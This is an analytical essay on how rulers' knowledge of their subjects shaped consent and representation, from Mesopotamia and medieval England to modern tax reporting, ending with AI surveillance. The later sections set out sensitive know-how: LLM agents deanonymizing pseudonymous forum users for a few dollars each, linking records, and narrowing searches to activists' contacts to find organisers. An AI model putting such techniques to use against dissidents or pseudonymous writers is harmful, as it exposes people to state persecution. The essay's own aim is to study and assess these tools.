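In the model, farmers whose growing conditions are hard to observe get stronger land rights but no greater say in government. The elite can threaten to evict a farmer whose crop fails when conditions seemed good. If those conditions are hard to judge, the elite will sometimes evict a farmer who worked hard, and farmers will want more income in return for accepting that risk. The elite may then do better by letting them keep their land.

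Benati and colleagues tested this on 44 Mesopotamian states and cities at fifty-year intervals from 3050 to 1750 BCE. They used growing-season temperatures from a climate simulation to measure growing conditions, because warmer seasons went with larger recorded cereal harvests. They used the spread of grapevines as their measure of hard-to-observe farming. Vines need grafting, pruning, watering and protection from pests throughout the year, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a grower has done this well.

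The results fit the model. Land rights were about 0.4 standard deviations stronger in places that began growing vines, but politics there was no more inclusive. Colder periods were associated with both stronger land rights and more power sharing. Power sharing was also associated with more public buildings and, more strongly, with conscripted armies. These results seriously challenge Ahmed and Stasavage, because the study follows the same places over time and finds no link between political power and production hidden from rulers.

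Vines are a narrow measure of what rulers could not see, though. Most Mesopotamian farmers grew cereals, and wine was a luxury for the elite. A king could have known much about his vineyards and little about his barley, or the reverse, and the study does not separately measure how much rulers knew about the main harvest. The lack of a link between vines and politics therefore does not show that ignorance about grain was unimportant.

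The climate evidence is less detailed than the number of places, 44, suggests. The simulation divides the region into squares about 375 kilometres wide, which correspond to just five climate zones, so many places share almost the same temperature history. Benati and colleagues report that their results hold after adjusting for this. They also estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature goes with a 2.4-standard-deviation fall in power sharing. Since 90% of the variation in temperature was between places rather than over time, few places can have experienced a change that large, so the estimate is more useful for showing the direction of the relationship than for predicting its size.

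For independent states, the score counts how many of three groups shared power: the temple, the royal family and the town elites. A "more inclusive" state was therefore not one that farmers governed. The newcomers who gained a say were priests, then military leaders and later merchants. In Ashur, for example, merchants came to dominate a city hall headed by magistrates who served for a year. These groups had skills that the existing rulers needed, such as organising irrigation, fighting or long-distance trade, and in this account their bargaining power came from being able to withhold that work.

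Mari fits both accounts. Its kings asked towns what they could pay, as Ahmed and Stasavage would expect, and it had poor soil and little rain, as Benati and colleagues would expect of a state that shared power.

### A parliament people were ordered to attend

Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that English kings were already powerful when Parliament emerged, and that they used their power to make people attend. On this account, the usual view of England as an example of taxpayers gaining representation by bargaining with a needy king gets the order wrong.

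Nobles who held land from the king had to come when he summoned them. From the eleventh century, failing to appear at the king's court marked a man as a rebel, and missing Parliament without a royal excuse carried penalties. No noble had a right to attend until the seventeenth century. The king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit the people who sent them. The requirement came from Roman law, where an agent could act for someone else in court. Full power helped the king because a town could not later refuse a tax that its representative had accepted. The towns and counties had to pay for the trip, and a knight's expenses could be twice his daily pay for military service.

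Representation began as a duty, and attendance by these representatives was irregular at first. They attended 6 of the 50 parliaments between 1258 and 1286, 17 of the 19 between 1311 and 1327, and all of them after that. Re-election became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained influence and a seat became worth having. By the early 1400s, people wanted seats enough that new laws were needed to stop outsiders from taking those that belonged to local people.

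Boucoyannis also argues that the rebel barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 were reacting to a government that had been taking too much. John had just lost a war in France, which makes the charter look like a concession by a weak king, but between 1199 and 1216 he raised more than six times as much, after inflation, as his predecessor had raised in thirty years. Only two of the charter's 63 articles concerned taxation, and later versions dropped both.

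On this account, the king's ability to tax his most powerful subjects was crucial, because nobles who could not escape taxes had a reason to attend parliament, organise and limit what he could do. In much of continental Europe, kings were too weak to tax the nobility and dealt mainly with towns, which were too weak to sustain a national parliament without the nobles. French towns bargained hard. Their representatives said they lacked the authority to agree, and some assemblies got their money back when a threatened war did not happen. Yet the French national assembly did not meet between 1614 and 1789. In 1295, 130 towns sent representatives to the assembly of Castile and León, but Castile, like France, became an absolute monarchy.

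The English evidence is persuasive about the order of events, but it comes from a handful of kingdoms that differed in many ways. Boucoyannis also takes the Crown's early strength as given, tracing it to the king's position as lord of all the land without fully explaining it. The Crown was strong only by European standards. By Stasavage's figures, the English king collected a tiny share of the economy compared with a Chinese emperor.

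Boucoyannis and Stasavage are partly explaining different things. Stasavage asks why a ruler would deal with a council at all, while Boucoyannis asks why one council became a lasting national parliament. She accepts that local bargaining over taxes was common across medieval Europe and that bargaining helped to extend rights once Parliament existed. But her evidence undermines the claim that Parliament itself began as a concession in return for taxes.

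A king can also be strong but badly informed. English kings could order every county to send a representative, yet Parliament continued to grant them the fifteenth as fixed local sums for almost three centuries. Those grants gave the king authority to collect money but very little information about who could afford to pay.

### Was ignorance the reason?

Early rulers could have reason to seek consent even if they were well informed. The Athenians needed rowers, the Huron chiefs had no means of coercion, and the English kings wanted decisions that bound distant towns. Each of these would have been a reason to hold an assembly even if the ruler had known the size of every harvest.

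A lack of information was not enough to make rulers seek national consent either. French kings in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries knew little about what their richest subjects owned, yet they governed for 175 years without a national assembly. They dealt with provincial assemblies in Brittany, Burgundy and Languedoc, and let the nobility keep its tax privileges. A ruler who lacks information may have to make concessions to some subjects, but these need not include a share in national government.

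Ignorance seems to have been one factor among several. Stasavage lists three conditions that favoured early democracy: a small territory, a ruler who did not know what people produced, and a ruler who needed the people more than they needed the ruler. These conditions often occurred together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The cross-cultural test isolates the information condition better than any of the historical cases, and it finds a modest association. The evidence from Mari shows that at least some kings used assemblies to learn what people could pay.

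In their appendix, Ahmed and Stasavage say that their theory does not imply any lasting commitment to councils. They expect council government to change if new technology makes production easier to observe. Their estimate suggests that a tenfold fall in the variation a ruler faced would reduce the share of societies with councils from about 60% to about 45%, even if the whole association were causal.

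## Why some well-informed states became democracies

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, many governments counted their people, mapped their land and made employers report wages, and they also gave far more people the vote. Americans amended their constitution to allow a federal income tax in 1913 and to give women the vote in 1920. Employers began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943, and in 1965 Congress outlawed the literacy tests that southern states had used to keep Black citizens from voting. If rulers shared power because they knew too little, these governments should have shared less of it as they learned more.

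### Registers before votes

Sweden had good records of its people unusually early. The Crown employed land surveyors from 1628 to map villages field by field. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an old statistical handbook, dates the first census to 1749. Parish clergy kept continuous population registers, and after 1860 they sent figures to the government every year. Political rights in Sweden depended on population figures, and the authorities accepted the clergy's reports as legal evidence.

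Democracy came to Sweden much later. Good records can support a narrow electorate as well as a universal one. From 1866, a Swedish man could vote for the lower house only if he had enough property or taxed income, so officials used their knowledge of people's wealth to exclude most men. A reform of 1909 gave nearly all men the vote, and women first voted in a national election in 1921.

*State First, Then Democracy* (D'Arcy and Nistotskaya 2015) used the history of land registers to explain how well governments perform today. Its published data cover 78 countries with fairly long experience of democracy. Countries that stayed autocratic are mostly missing, so the data are useful for comparing democracies but not for finding out whether early registers made democracy more likely.

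*No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) compares countries between 1980 and 2010 to test whether information raises tax revenue. It uses the quality of a state's census to measure legibility, or how much the state knows about its population. People tend to give round ages such as 40 or 45 where birth records are poor, so an excess of round ages suggests low legibility. After controlling for income, democracy, population density and terrain, a one-standard-deviation rise in legibility was associated with extra tax revenue worth 3.1% of GDP. Revenue from personal income tax showed no clear link, although that tax requires detailed knowledge of individuals.

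A comparison like this cannot show which came first, so vom Hau and colleagues also studied nineteenth-century Chile and Argentina. Chile's census of the 1830s covered only about half of its administrative units, and its land register listed about 12,000 rural properties. Officials later valued more than 43,000 properties, and taxes other than customs duties grew almost 40-fold between 1840 and 1875. Argentina opened a national statistics office in 1864 with a staff of five. Tax revenue rose from 2% of GDP that year to 7% around the end of the century.

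Voting rights widened in both countries over roughly the same decades. Chile in effect dropped its income requirement for literate men in 1874, and Argentina made voting secret and compulsory for men in 1912, using military enlistment lists as the electoral roll. Better records also helped with elections. In 1834, Chilean officials complained that a lack of reliable population figures made it hard to allocate seats in Congress and organise voting. But both countries had military dictatorships in the twentieth century, so good records did not guarantee democracy.

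Argentina offers a fairly direct example of informational bargaining power. Industrialists were reluctant to help the statisticians, many of whom favoured free trade. In the 1890s, industries that had gained more tariff protection, such as wine, flour and beer, cooperated more. The 1895 census counted factories accurately but recorded their output and capital poorly. Landowners were more willing to help because they wanted secure property rights and better forecasts of harvests and prices. These groups gained favourable economic policy, which vom Hau and colleagues do not link to the widening of the vote.

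### Income that somebody else reports

Modern tax offices get much of their information from third-party reporting by employers and banks. A worker who declares less than her employer reported is easy to catch, because a clerk or a computer can compare the two numbers without visiting her or asking her neighbours.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much difference this makes, using a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, randomly chosen people from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

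Danes evaded tax on almost none of the income that third parties reported, but on around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2%. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported. The true gap between the two evasion rates is probably wider, since even a thorough audit will miss some cash payments.

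A Danish employee therefore has almost no information rent on her wages, while a builder whose customers pay in cash may still have a large one. Danish employees have kept their say in government, in a country with some of the highest taxes in the world, although the simplest version of the argument about consent implies that they should have lost it long ago.

These results also help to test the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance, which the political scientist Margaret Levi described in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her account, people pay taxes because they think the bargain is fair and expect others to pay too, with penalties in the background. If Danes paid mainly for this reason, we would expect them to be about equally honest about both kinds of income, but they were far more honest about income the state could already see. Fairness may still matter when voters decide how high taxes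 should be and whether employers must report wages, but an audit cannot measure that influence.

### Armies and unrest

Democracy may have spread because governments had reasons to seek consent besides their need for information. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) reviews a common account of early modern Europe, in which the rising cost of war forced rulers to tax ordinary people systematically, and taxpayers resisted until rulers gave them public services and representation. Boucoyannis's work on England gives reason to doubt that parliaments began this way, but the account fits the later widening of the vote better.

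In Sweden, the state's need for soldiers and its fear of revolution both seem to have mattered. Parliament introduced universal conscription in 1901, and campaigners for the vote adopted the slogan "one man, one vote, one rifle". In November 1918, days after revolution broke out in Germany, the Swedish government proposed giving women the vote and ending a system that gave richer people more votes in local elections. Conservatives who had blocked these reforms then gave way. Registers helped the army find every young man, but the government still needed those men to serve and workers not to rebel.

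The need for soldiers was not enough to make a state democratic, though. Tsarist Russia conscripted millions of men without giving them free elections. But if well-informed governments depended on their people mainly because of needs like these, AI would affect consent more by replacing soldiers and workers than by improving tax records.

### People who are taxed ask for more

Another possibility is that being registered and taxed makes people demand a say. Weigel tested this in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015, the provincial government lost a diamond-rich area when the country redrew its provinces. Revenue fell by 40%, according to the finance minister, and the governor turned to the property tax, which almost nobody had ever paid.

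The government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods in 2016. They went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a typical household's daily income. Elsewhere, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, as before. Violence later made one district too dangerous to survey, which left 356 neighbourhoods in the study.

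The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then looked at whether people attended town hall meetings held by the government or dropped off an evaluation of its performance at a box in the city centre. In neighbourhoods without the campaign, 16% of people did at least one of these things. The campaign raised this by 5 percentage points, or 31%, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading over the months Weigel observed.

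Most comments at the meetings were demands for public services or a more inclusive government in return for future taxes. One person complained about erosion and asked "so why should we pay?" Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people whose homes had a taxpayer number were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than those whom collectors had missed. Among registered people, those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who had not. Weigel thinks collectors mostly missed houses by accident, but taxpayer numbers were not randomly assigned, so the comparison between registered and missed homes is weaker evidence than the main result.

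The campaign also made people believe that the government knew more about taxpayers. They became less hidden and more demanding, the reverse of what we would expect if being hidden were their main source of leverage. But the government's new knowledge did not let it collect the money. Owners could bargain because they could still refuse to pay. Nearly nine in ten did not pay, and the government rarely punished them.

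The experiment measured what people asked for, not whether they got it. Congo's government cancelled elections in 2016 and 2017, and the people of Kananga had few other formal ways to influence it. In *Delegating Tax Collection Does Not Adversely Affect Demand for Accountability*, Ahrenshop, Bergeron and colleagues (2023) later compared 101 neighbourhoods in the city where either state agents or local chiefs collected the tax, and found that using chiefs did not reduce people's demands on the state.

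A collector at the door makes taxation hard to ignore and gives the property owner a chance to refuse. A Danish employer deducts tax before the employee receives her pay, so the tax is easier to ignore and she has no similar chance to refuse. If people demand a say in government partly because somebody has to ask them for money, automatic collection might weaken that demand. The Kananga experiment could not test this, because collectors asked for payment in every neighbourhood that the campaign reached.

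### Laws that limit what officials may know

Democracies have also limited what officials may learn and how they may use it. In 1958, the United States Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. In 1976, after President Nixon's staff tried to use the tax service against his opponents, Congress restricted who in government could see tax returns. These rules separate information about people's finances from information about their activities, so the tax office could learn a voter's income without the police learning which organisations the voter had joined.

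*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati, 2026) gives a theory of how such limits work and why they may now be failing. It contrasts legibility with "privacy", the protected sphere in which people act outside the state's full view. "Opacity" is how much of people's lives actually remains out of view in a society at a given time. It depends on technology and people's habits as well as law. A country with weak privacy laws where everyone uses encrypted messages could be as opaque as one with strict laws and little encryption.

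In their account, a new technology raises legibility quickly and cheaply, and courts and legislatures respond later. Their main example is the bulk collection of American phone records. Congress passed the law behind it in 2001, and the programme was running by 2006. The public learned of it in 2013, after a secret court had renewed it more than thirty times. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, but the narrower system that replaced it still gathered more than 434 million records under one provision in 2018.

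Delay matters partly because a new limit on collection usually leaves existing records and past prosecutions in place. Records also spread between agencies. A lawsuit in Oregon alleges that state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years, despite a law restricting such cooperation. Alston and Carugati conclude that mistakes in favour of legibility last longer than mistakes in favour of privacy. Legibility would therefore rise even if courts erred equally often in both directions.

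As an invented example, suppose each new technology lowers opacity by 10 points, and the law restores 6 of them five years later. If a new technology arrives every twenty years, opacity falls by an average of 2 points per decade. If one arrives every two years, it falls by 20 points per decade, and two or three legal corrections are always pending.

Alston and Carugati argue that the constitutional problem arises when the decline in opacity accelerates. If O(t) is opacity at time t, they define a ratchet as dO/dt < 0 and acceleration as d²O/dt² < 0. Acceleration makes the problem more urgent, but the example shows that it isn't necessary, because opacity keeps falling if each correction is only partial. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether corrections are partial. Alston and Carugati support that claim with American cases and do not measure opacity over time.

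Some of their own cases are more hopeful. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, has placed about 90,000 number-plate readers in roughly 6,000 American municipalities without any comprehensive federal law. Once people noticed, some towns refused or removed the cameras, and Oregon's law regulating them took effect in March 2026. Officials do not always impose greater legibility, since voters have also asked for it, for instance to find missing children and stolen cars.

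Alston and Carugati also think that too much surveillance is self-defeating, because people who distrust the state cooperate less. But the Danish results suggest that a government that gets its information from employers may lose little revenue when employees stop trusting it, at least until they find ways to be paid in cash or vote for different tax laws.

Legal limits also work only if someone enforces them. Dutch population registers before the Second World War recorded people's religion. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it took control of these records and used them to find Jews. Law can help explain why a well-informed democracy stays democratic, but it offers much less protection once courts and voters no longer control the government.

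### When fewer people handle the information

In all of these cases, the state relied on many people for its information. Swedish clergy kept the registers, Chilean landowners helped to collect farm statistics, and Danish employers reported wages. Some of these people could bargain with the state or delay its plans. Catholic clergy in Chile wanted to keep control of records of births, marriages and deaths, and a bill for a civil registry that reached Congress in 1868 did not pass until 1884. None of these groups represented the whole population, but officials had to persuade or compel them, which took time and made it harder to keep a new kind of record secret.

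Officials can now often buy information instead. According to Alston and Carugati, the American immigration service has bought access to utility records that can locate three in four adults. Under Supreme Court decisions from 1976 and 1979, people generally lose constitutional protection for records that they hand to a bank or phone company. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for long histories of a phone's location, but it left the rule in place for most other records. Legislatures had approved the purpose of third-party reporting, but a purchase may need no new law, and the people in the records may never hear of it.

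Companies can still limit what the state learns about citizens. Police requests to Google for every phone near a crime scene grew from a few in 2016 to more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the Supreme Court heard a challenge in April 2026, Google had changed how it stored location data, which made these requests largely obsolete. In 2016, Apple resisted an order to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone, but the FBI then paid another company to unlock it. Firms that hold data have some of the power to refuse the state that employers and clergy once had, but they use it for their own reasons and can also sell the data.

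The older cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a democracy learns more about incomes through employers and banks, under laws that voters can change, but a poor guide to what happens when a government uses its own cameras and software to work out who is organising against it. The records behind Swedish conscription and Danish tax returns did not give officials that kind of knowledge, and a government with its own surveillance tools would not need employers or parish priests to agree before collecting it.

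## What AI can and cannot tell a state

A government that watches people with its own equipment still needs five steps to reach a decision about a particular person. Suppose a woman stands outside a ministry. A camera records her (sensing), and software matches her face to a name (identification). Officials connect the name to her phone, her payments and any earlier police reports (linking). They or their software then estimate whether she is planning a protest or waiting for a bus (inference). Finally, the police visit her or leave her alone (action).

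Mistakes add up, so if each of the first four steps were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, the police would get all four right only about 66% of the time. AI has improved sensing, identification and linking much more than inference, the step that matters most to a ruler who wants to know what people may do.

### Footage that police can search

Street cameras used to record far more than anyone could watch. To find a woman in a red hat, an officer had to know roughly where and when she had been filmed and then watch the recordings.

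Chinese local authorities are fitting millions of old cameras with vision and language models, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which draws on the *Financial Times* article *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (2026). For the *Financial Times* article, Olcott analysed more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people familiar with the contracts. China's older system could find a person automatically only if the police supplied a matching image. Hikvision, the country's biggest video surveillance company, now sells equipment that lets an officer search footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat".

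The new equipment can also raise an alarm before anyone searches, for instance when a crowd forms or someone lingers by a bridge. Chinese firms have sold cruder alarms for some time. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* reports that from 2021 Dahua, another manufacturer, offered software that alerted police when somebody held up a banner.

The spending is smaller than talk of "millions" of cameras might suggest. Olcott gives no count of upgraded cameras. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 of them, or about $760 each, and the 12 tenders in the investigation ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 30 billion, a tenth of what analysts think the first generation of equipment cost. But a modest budget may still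 cover many cameras, because some police forces keep their old ones and replace only the servers that collect the footage.

The evidence so far is about saved labour. Industry executives told Olcott that the upgrade "saves a lot of time" for police forces that already have it, such as Hangzhou's. Nobody has published figures on how often a text search misses the right person or returns the wrong one. A search for a woman in a red hat may return every woman who wore one that day.

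### Putting a name to a face or an account

Police used to identify a recorded face by checking papers, asking witnesses or relying on an officer to recognise the person. Software can now compare the face with millions of stored photographs, but it can miss a person who is in the database or match a face to the wrong person.

NIST, the American standards agency, compares facial recognition programs by setting each one so that three searches in a thousand produce a false match and then counting the misses (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score*). In 2023 and 2024, the leading programs missed one or two people in a thousand (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*; ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its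 errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

A false match rate of three in a thousand is low for a single search, but the errors add up when police scan crowds. If they scanned a million passers-by who were not in their database, they would get about 3,000 false matches at that setting, even if the street pictures were as good as the test photographs.

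In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother of NIST described adding his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten programs. They ranked him first from a photograph in full profile and from one taken 17 years after the portrait, although a few difficult pictures produced a miss or a weak match. Grother concluded that a search with leading software will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and it is not too blurred, dark, tilted or obscured.

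The remaining errors affect some people much more than others. A Clearview AI program that Grother examined missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. In another example, a setting that allowed two false matches per thousand searches overall produced one in about 16 searches for East Asian women and one in about 1,300 for East European men. A police chief who knew only the overall rate would badly underestimate how often the software would match women to the wrong person in an East Asian district.

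Police often set the software to return a fixed number of likely faces, however low their scores. If the person they want is not in the database, every face on the list is the wrong one, and only the officer's judgement can prevent a mistake. Grother notes that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after searches wrongly pointed to them.

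People who write under a pseudonym have long relied on a different protection, the hours an investigator would need to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove this protection. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links from a summary of each user's posts and gave it to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a government could investigate a million accounts for a few million dollars.

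These users had made their identities public, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. In a harder test, the agent tried to identify scientists from 33 interviews that Anthropic, an AI company, had partly redacted before publishing. It correctly identified about nine and got two wrong. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would. The models made the search cheap enough to try on almost anyone.

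### Joining records, including records the state buys

A name is more useful to the police if it leads them to other records. When separate offices held those records, an officer had to ask for them one at a time, and each delay or refusal gave people some protection. Combining the records has been difficult even for governments that spend heavily on it. Around 2020, ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 Chinese procurement notices and found that coordination between the country's cameras and other surveillance tools was "partial at best". Olcott still found fragmented software in 2026.

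The Chinese government went furthest in Xinjiang, where it used a police platform to monitor the Uyghur minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of AI systems in six countries, describes how officials used the platform to combine biometric, medical, utility, location and communications records with data on second-hand cars. The Russian authorities presented their face recognition system in the Moscow metro as a more convenient way to pay. They also connected it to passport and public service databases, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

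A government can also buy records that it would struggle to collect itself, as the American immigration service did with utility records. Because a company has already gathered the data, officials do not need a new form or the cooperation of the people the data describes. Sometimes police do not need to pay. The businesses and homeowners' associations that install number-plate readers from Flock Safety own the recordings, and Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing arrangements had given federal agencies a way around state laws. Police must enter a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to check.

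Companies often remove names from the data they sell, but this offers little protection. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that postcode, birth date and sex singled out 87% of Americans, and that four points in place and time singled out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. A buyer of "anonymous" location data who knows where a woman lives and works, and two other places she has been, can probably find the rest of her movements.

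This kind of matching used to work mainly on neat tables of dates, places or ratings. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They adjusted each method so that 99% of its matches would be correct. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the accounts, and language models found 45.1%.

Finding an account gets harder as the number of candidates grows. With 90% of their matches correct, the models found 68% of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the models would find about 27% among 100 million, but this extrapolates to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested. Their models date from around the end of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

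Models are also much better at linking a person's posts when that person has written more. In a separate test with film discussions on Reddit, models linked two sets of posts by the same person 3% of the time when the sets had one film in common and 48% of the time when they shared ten or more.

### From behaviour to intention

At this point, officials may know the name of the woman outside the ministry, where she works and whom she phones, but these records don't show what she intends. Police have traditionally tried to learn that from informers and interrogations, or guessed it from crude signs. A Shanghai police project reported by Radio Free Asia in 2023 was meant to generate automatic alerts about the movements of 26 categories of people, including university staff, foreign journalists and families with unusual electricity use.

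In Xinjiang, the police had advanced software for recognising people, but Sania and colleagues report that they used simple rules rather than learned predictions to decide whom to detain. Emotions and facial expressions were among the signs that counted against people. The authorities could detain people on a huge scale without being able to predict what any of them would do.

Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported from a Beijing exhibition where firms showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". A camera might well detect a fast pulse, but the person may have just run for a bus.

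Language models are good at inferring facts such as a person's job, interests or home city from ordinary posts, and the unmasking experiments depended on this. Researchers can check these inferences against the truth, but predictions about conduct are much harder to check. Sania and colleagues found little public information about how most of the six systems had performed in tests. One exception was a program that Amsterdam developed to find welfare fraud. In tests, it wrongly flagged applications from people without Dutch nationality more often than other applications, and the city abandoned it after a series of bias audits. Welfare fraud is easier to predict than a protest, because a city can investigate past claims and learn which ones were fraudulent.

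### Acting on an alert

Somebody still has to decide what to do with an alert. According to DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, Chinese police increasingly direct their units from command centres using data that AI has sifted, and language models are taking over some of that analysis. Governments usually promise that people will make the final decision. When Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026, they said officers would review everything it flagged (Zhao 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

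The value of human review depends on how long it takes. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts using Lavender, a system for identifying militants in Gaza, spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man. The system's error rate was about 10%.

The pressure on officials to hurry grows with the number of alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that if officials let software act alone, a small error rate affects thousands of people, but if they insist on careful checks, alerts pile up and the government loses the speed it wanted from the software.

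### Looking for one person in ten thousand

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. Its surveillance system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Although the system sounds accurate, it will flag 9,000 organisers and about 1 million other people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged people will be an organiser.

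In general, if a share b of the population are organisers, s is the share of them that the system catches, and f is the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged people who are organisers = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Because b is so small here, f has to be tiny before most flags are correct.

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Organisers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
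|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9,000 | about 1,000 | 90% |

Even the first row is useful to a patient police force, because it cuts the search from 100 million people to about 1 million and loses only a tenth of the organisers. At an hour per case, 500 officers working 2,000 hours a year could check them all within a year. At 20 seconds per case, three officers could do it in the same time, but they would learn almost nothing about most of the people they checked.

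The consequences are far worse if the police arrest everyone flagged. A million harmless people would lose their freedom, and their families and friends would know they had done nothing. An individual might still have good reason to stay quiet, because in this example a person who obeys has a 1% chance of arrest and an organiser has a 90% chance. Mass arrests would remove the reason to obey only if they became so indiscriminate that quiet people were in nearly as much danger as organisers, or if people could not tell that obedience made them safer.

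The police can also improve their results by searching a smaller group in which organisers are more common. Suppose 5,000 of the organisers are among the 1 million people in regular contact with known activists. If the police use the same system on this group alone, it flags 4,500 organisers and 9,950 others. They miss the 5,000 organisers outside the group, but 31% of the flags are correct, a far higher share than before.

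### The calibration dilemma

A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which officials act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If the threshold is low, the police catch more organisers but also harass more harmless people, who may turn against the government. If it is high, the police leave more people alone but have blind spots that opponents can exploit. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers swing between the two, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

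China's pandemic health code gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could stop people from travelling or leaving home, and those who received one by mistake had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. The government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions soon after protests in November 2022, though it also detained some protesters.

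This example supports their argument only loosely. The health code was meant to estimate the risk of infection, not disloyalty. Officials in Henan deliberately misused it, so the red codes there were not the statistical errors that the dilemma is about. Economic strain also gave the government another reason to lift the restrictions. The episode shows that an autocracy can change course quickly after angering people, but it is weak evidence that thresholds for finding dissidents swing in the same way.

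Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic," they write of the search for rare threats. With any given system, officials can indeed reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, as long as some harmless people look more suspicious than some organisers. But a better system can reduce both, which changes the numbers that go into the same formula. If engineers improved the system in the example to catch 95% of organisers and wrongly flag 0.01% of other people, it would miss half as many organisers and flag a hundredth as many harmless people.

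AI can already identify more people without a higher error rate. In NIST tests that hold the false match rate fixed, the leading programs have missed fewer and fewer people. When Lermen and colleagues held the share of correct matches at 99%, language models found about 450 times as many accounts as the older method.

Predicting intentions may be different from recognising faces, because progress depends on data as much as on computing power. Engineers can train face recognition on many photographs known to show the same person. There are few protest organisers, and the police know only about those they have caught. If the police arrest a man before he acts, they cannot find out whether he would have organised a protest, so they cannot correct the system if it was wrong. People also change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention. Anastasopoulos and Lian link this to Goodhart's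 law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

Some prediction errors would remain however good the software became. If two people have identical records and one of them will decide next month to organise a protest, no software can tell from those records which one it will be. More sensors could reduce such errors by making the records less alike, but nobody has measured how far they could fall.

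Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is therefore strongest against a system that screens a whole population for intentions. They accept that AI can identify known individuals and confirm a suspect's identity. A ruler who wants to arrest organisers before a protest may need little more than that, because organising usually involves contacting other people, some of whom the police may already know.

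### False loyalty and false reports

The arithmetic assumes that the records are truthful, but frightened people have reasons to mislead the state. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw on the work of the economist Timur Kuran, who used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public to avoid the bad consequences of being honest.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 600 support the government and 400 oppose it. If everyone can post safely, their posts will show 60% support. If fear leads 380 of the opponents to post pro-government slogans, the posts will show 98% support. They would still show 98% if real support fell to 30% and only 20 people spoke out. Software trained on these posts would label most opponents as loyal, and the government would not notice that it had lost half its supporters. Harsher punishment would make the data less accurate by leading more opponents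 to hide their views.

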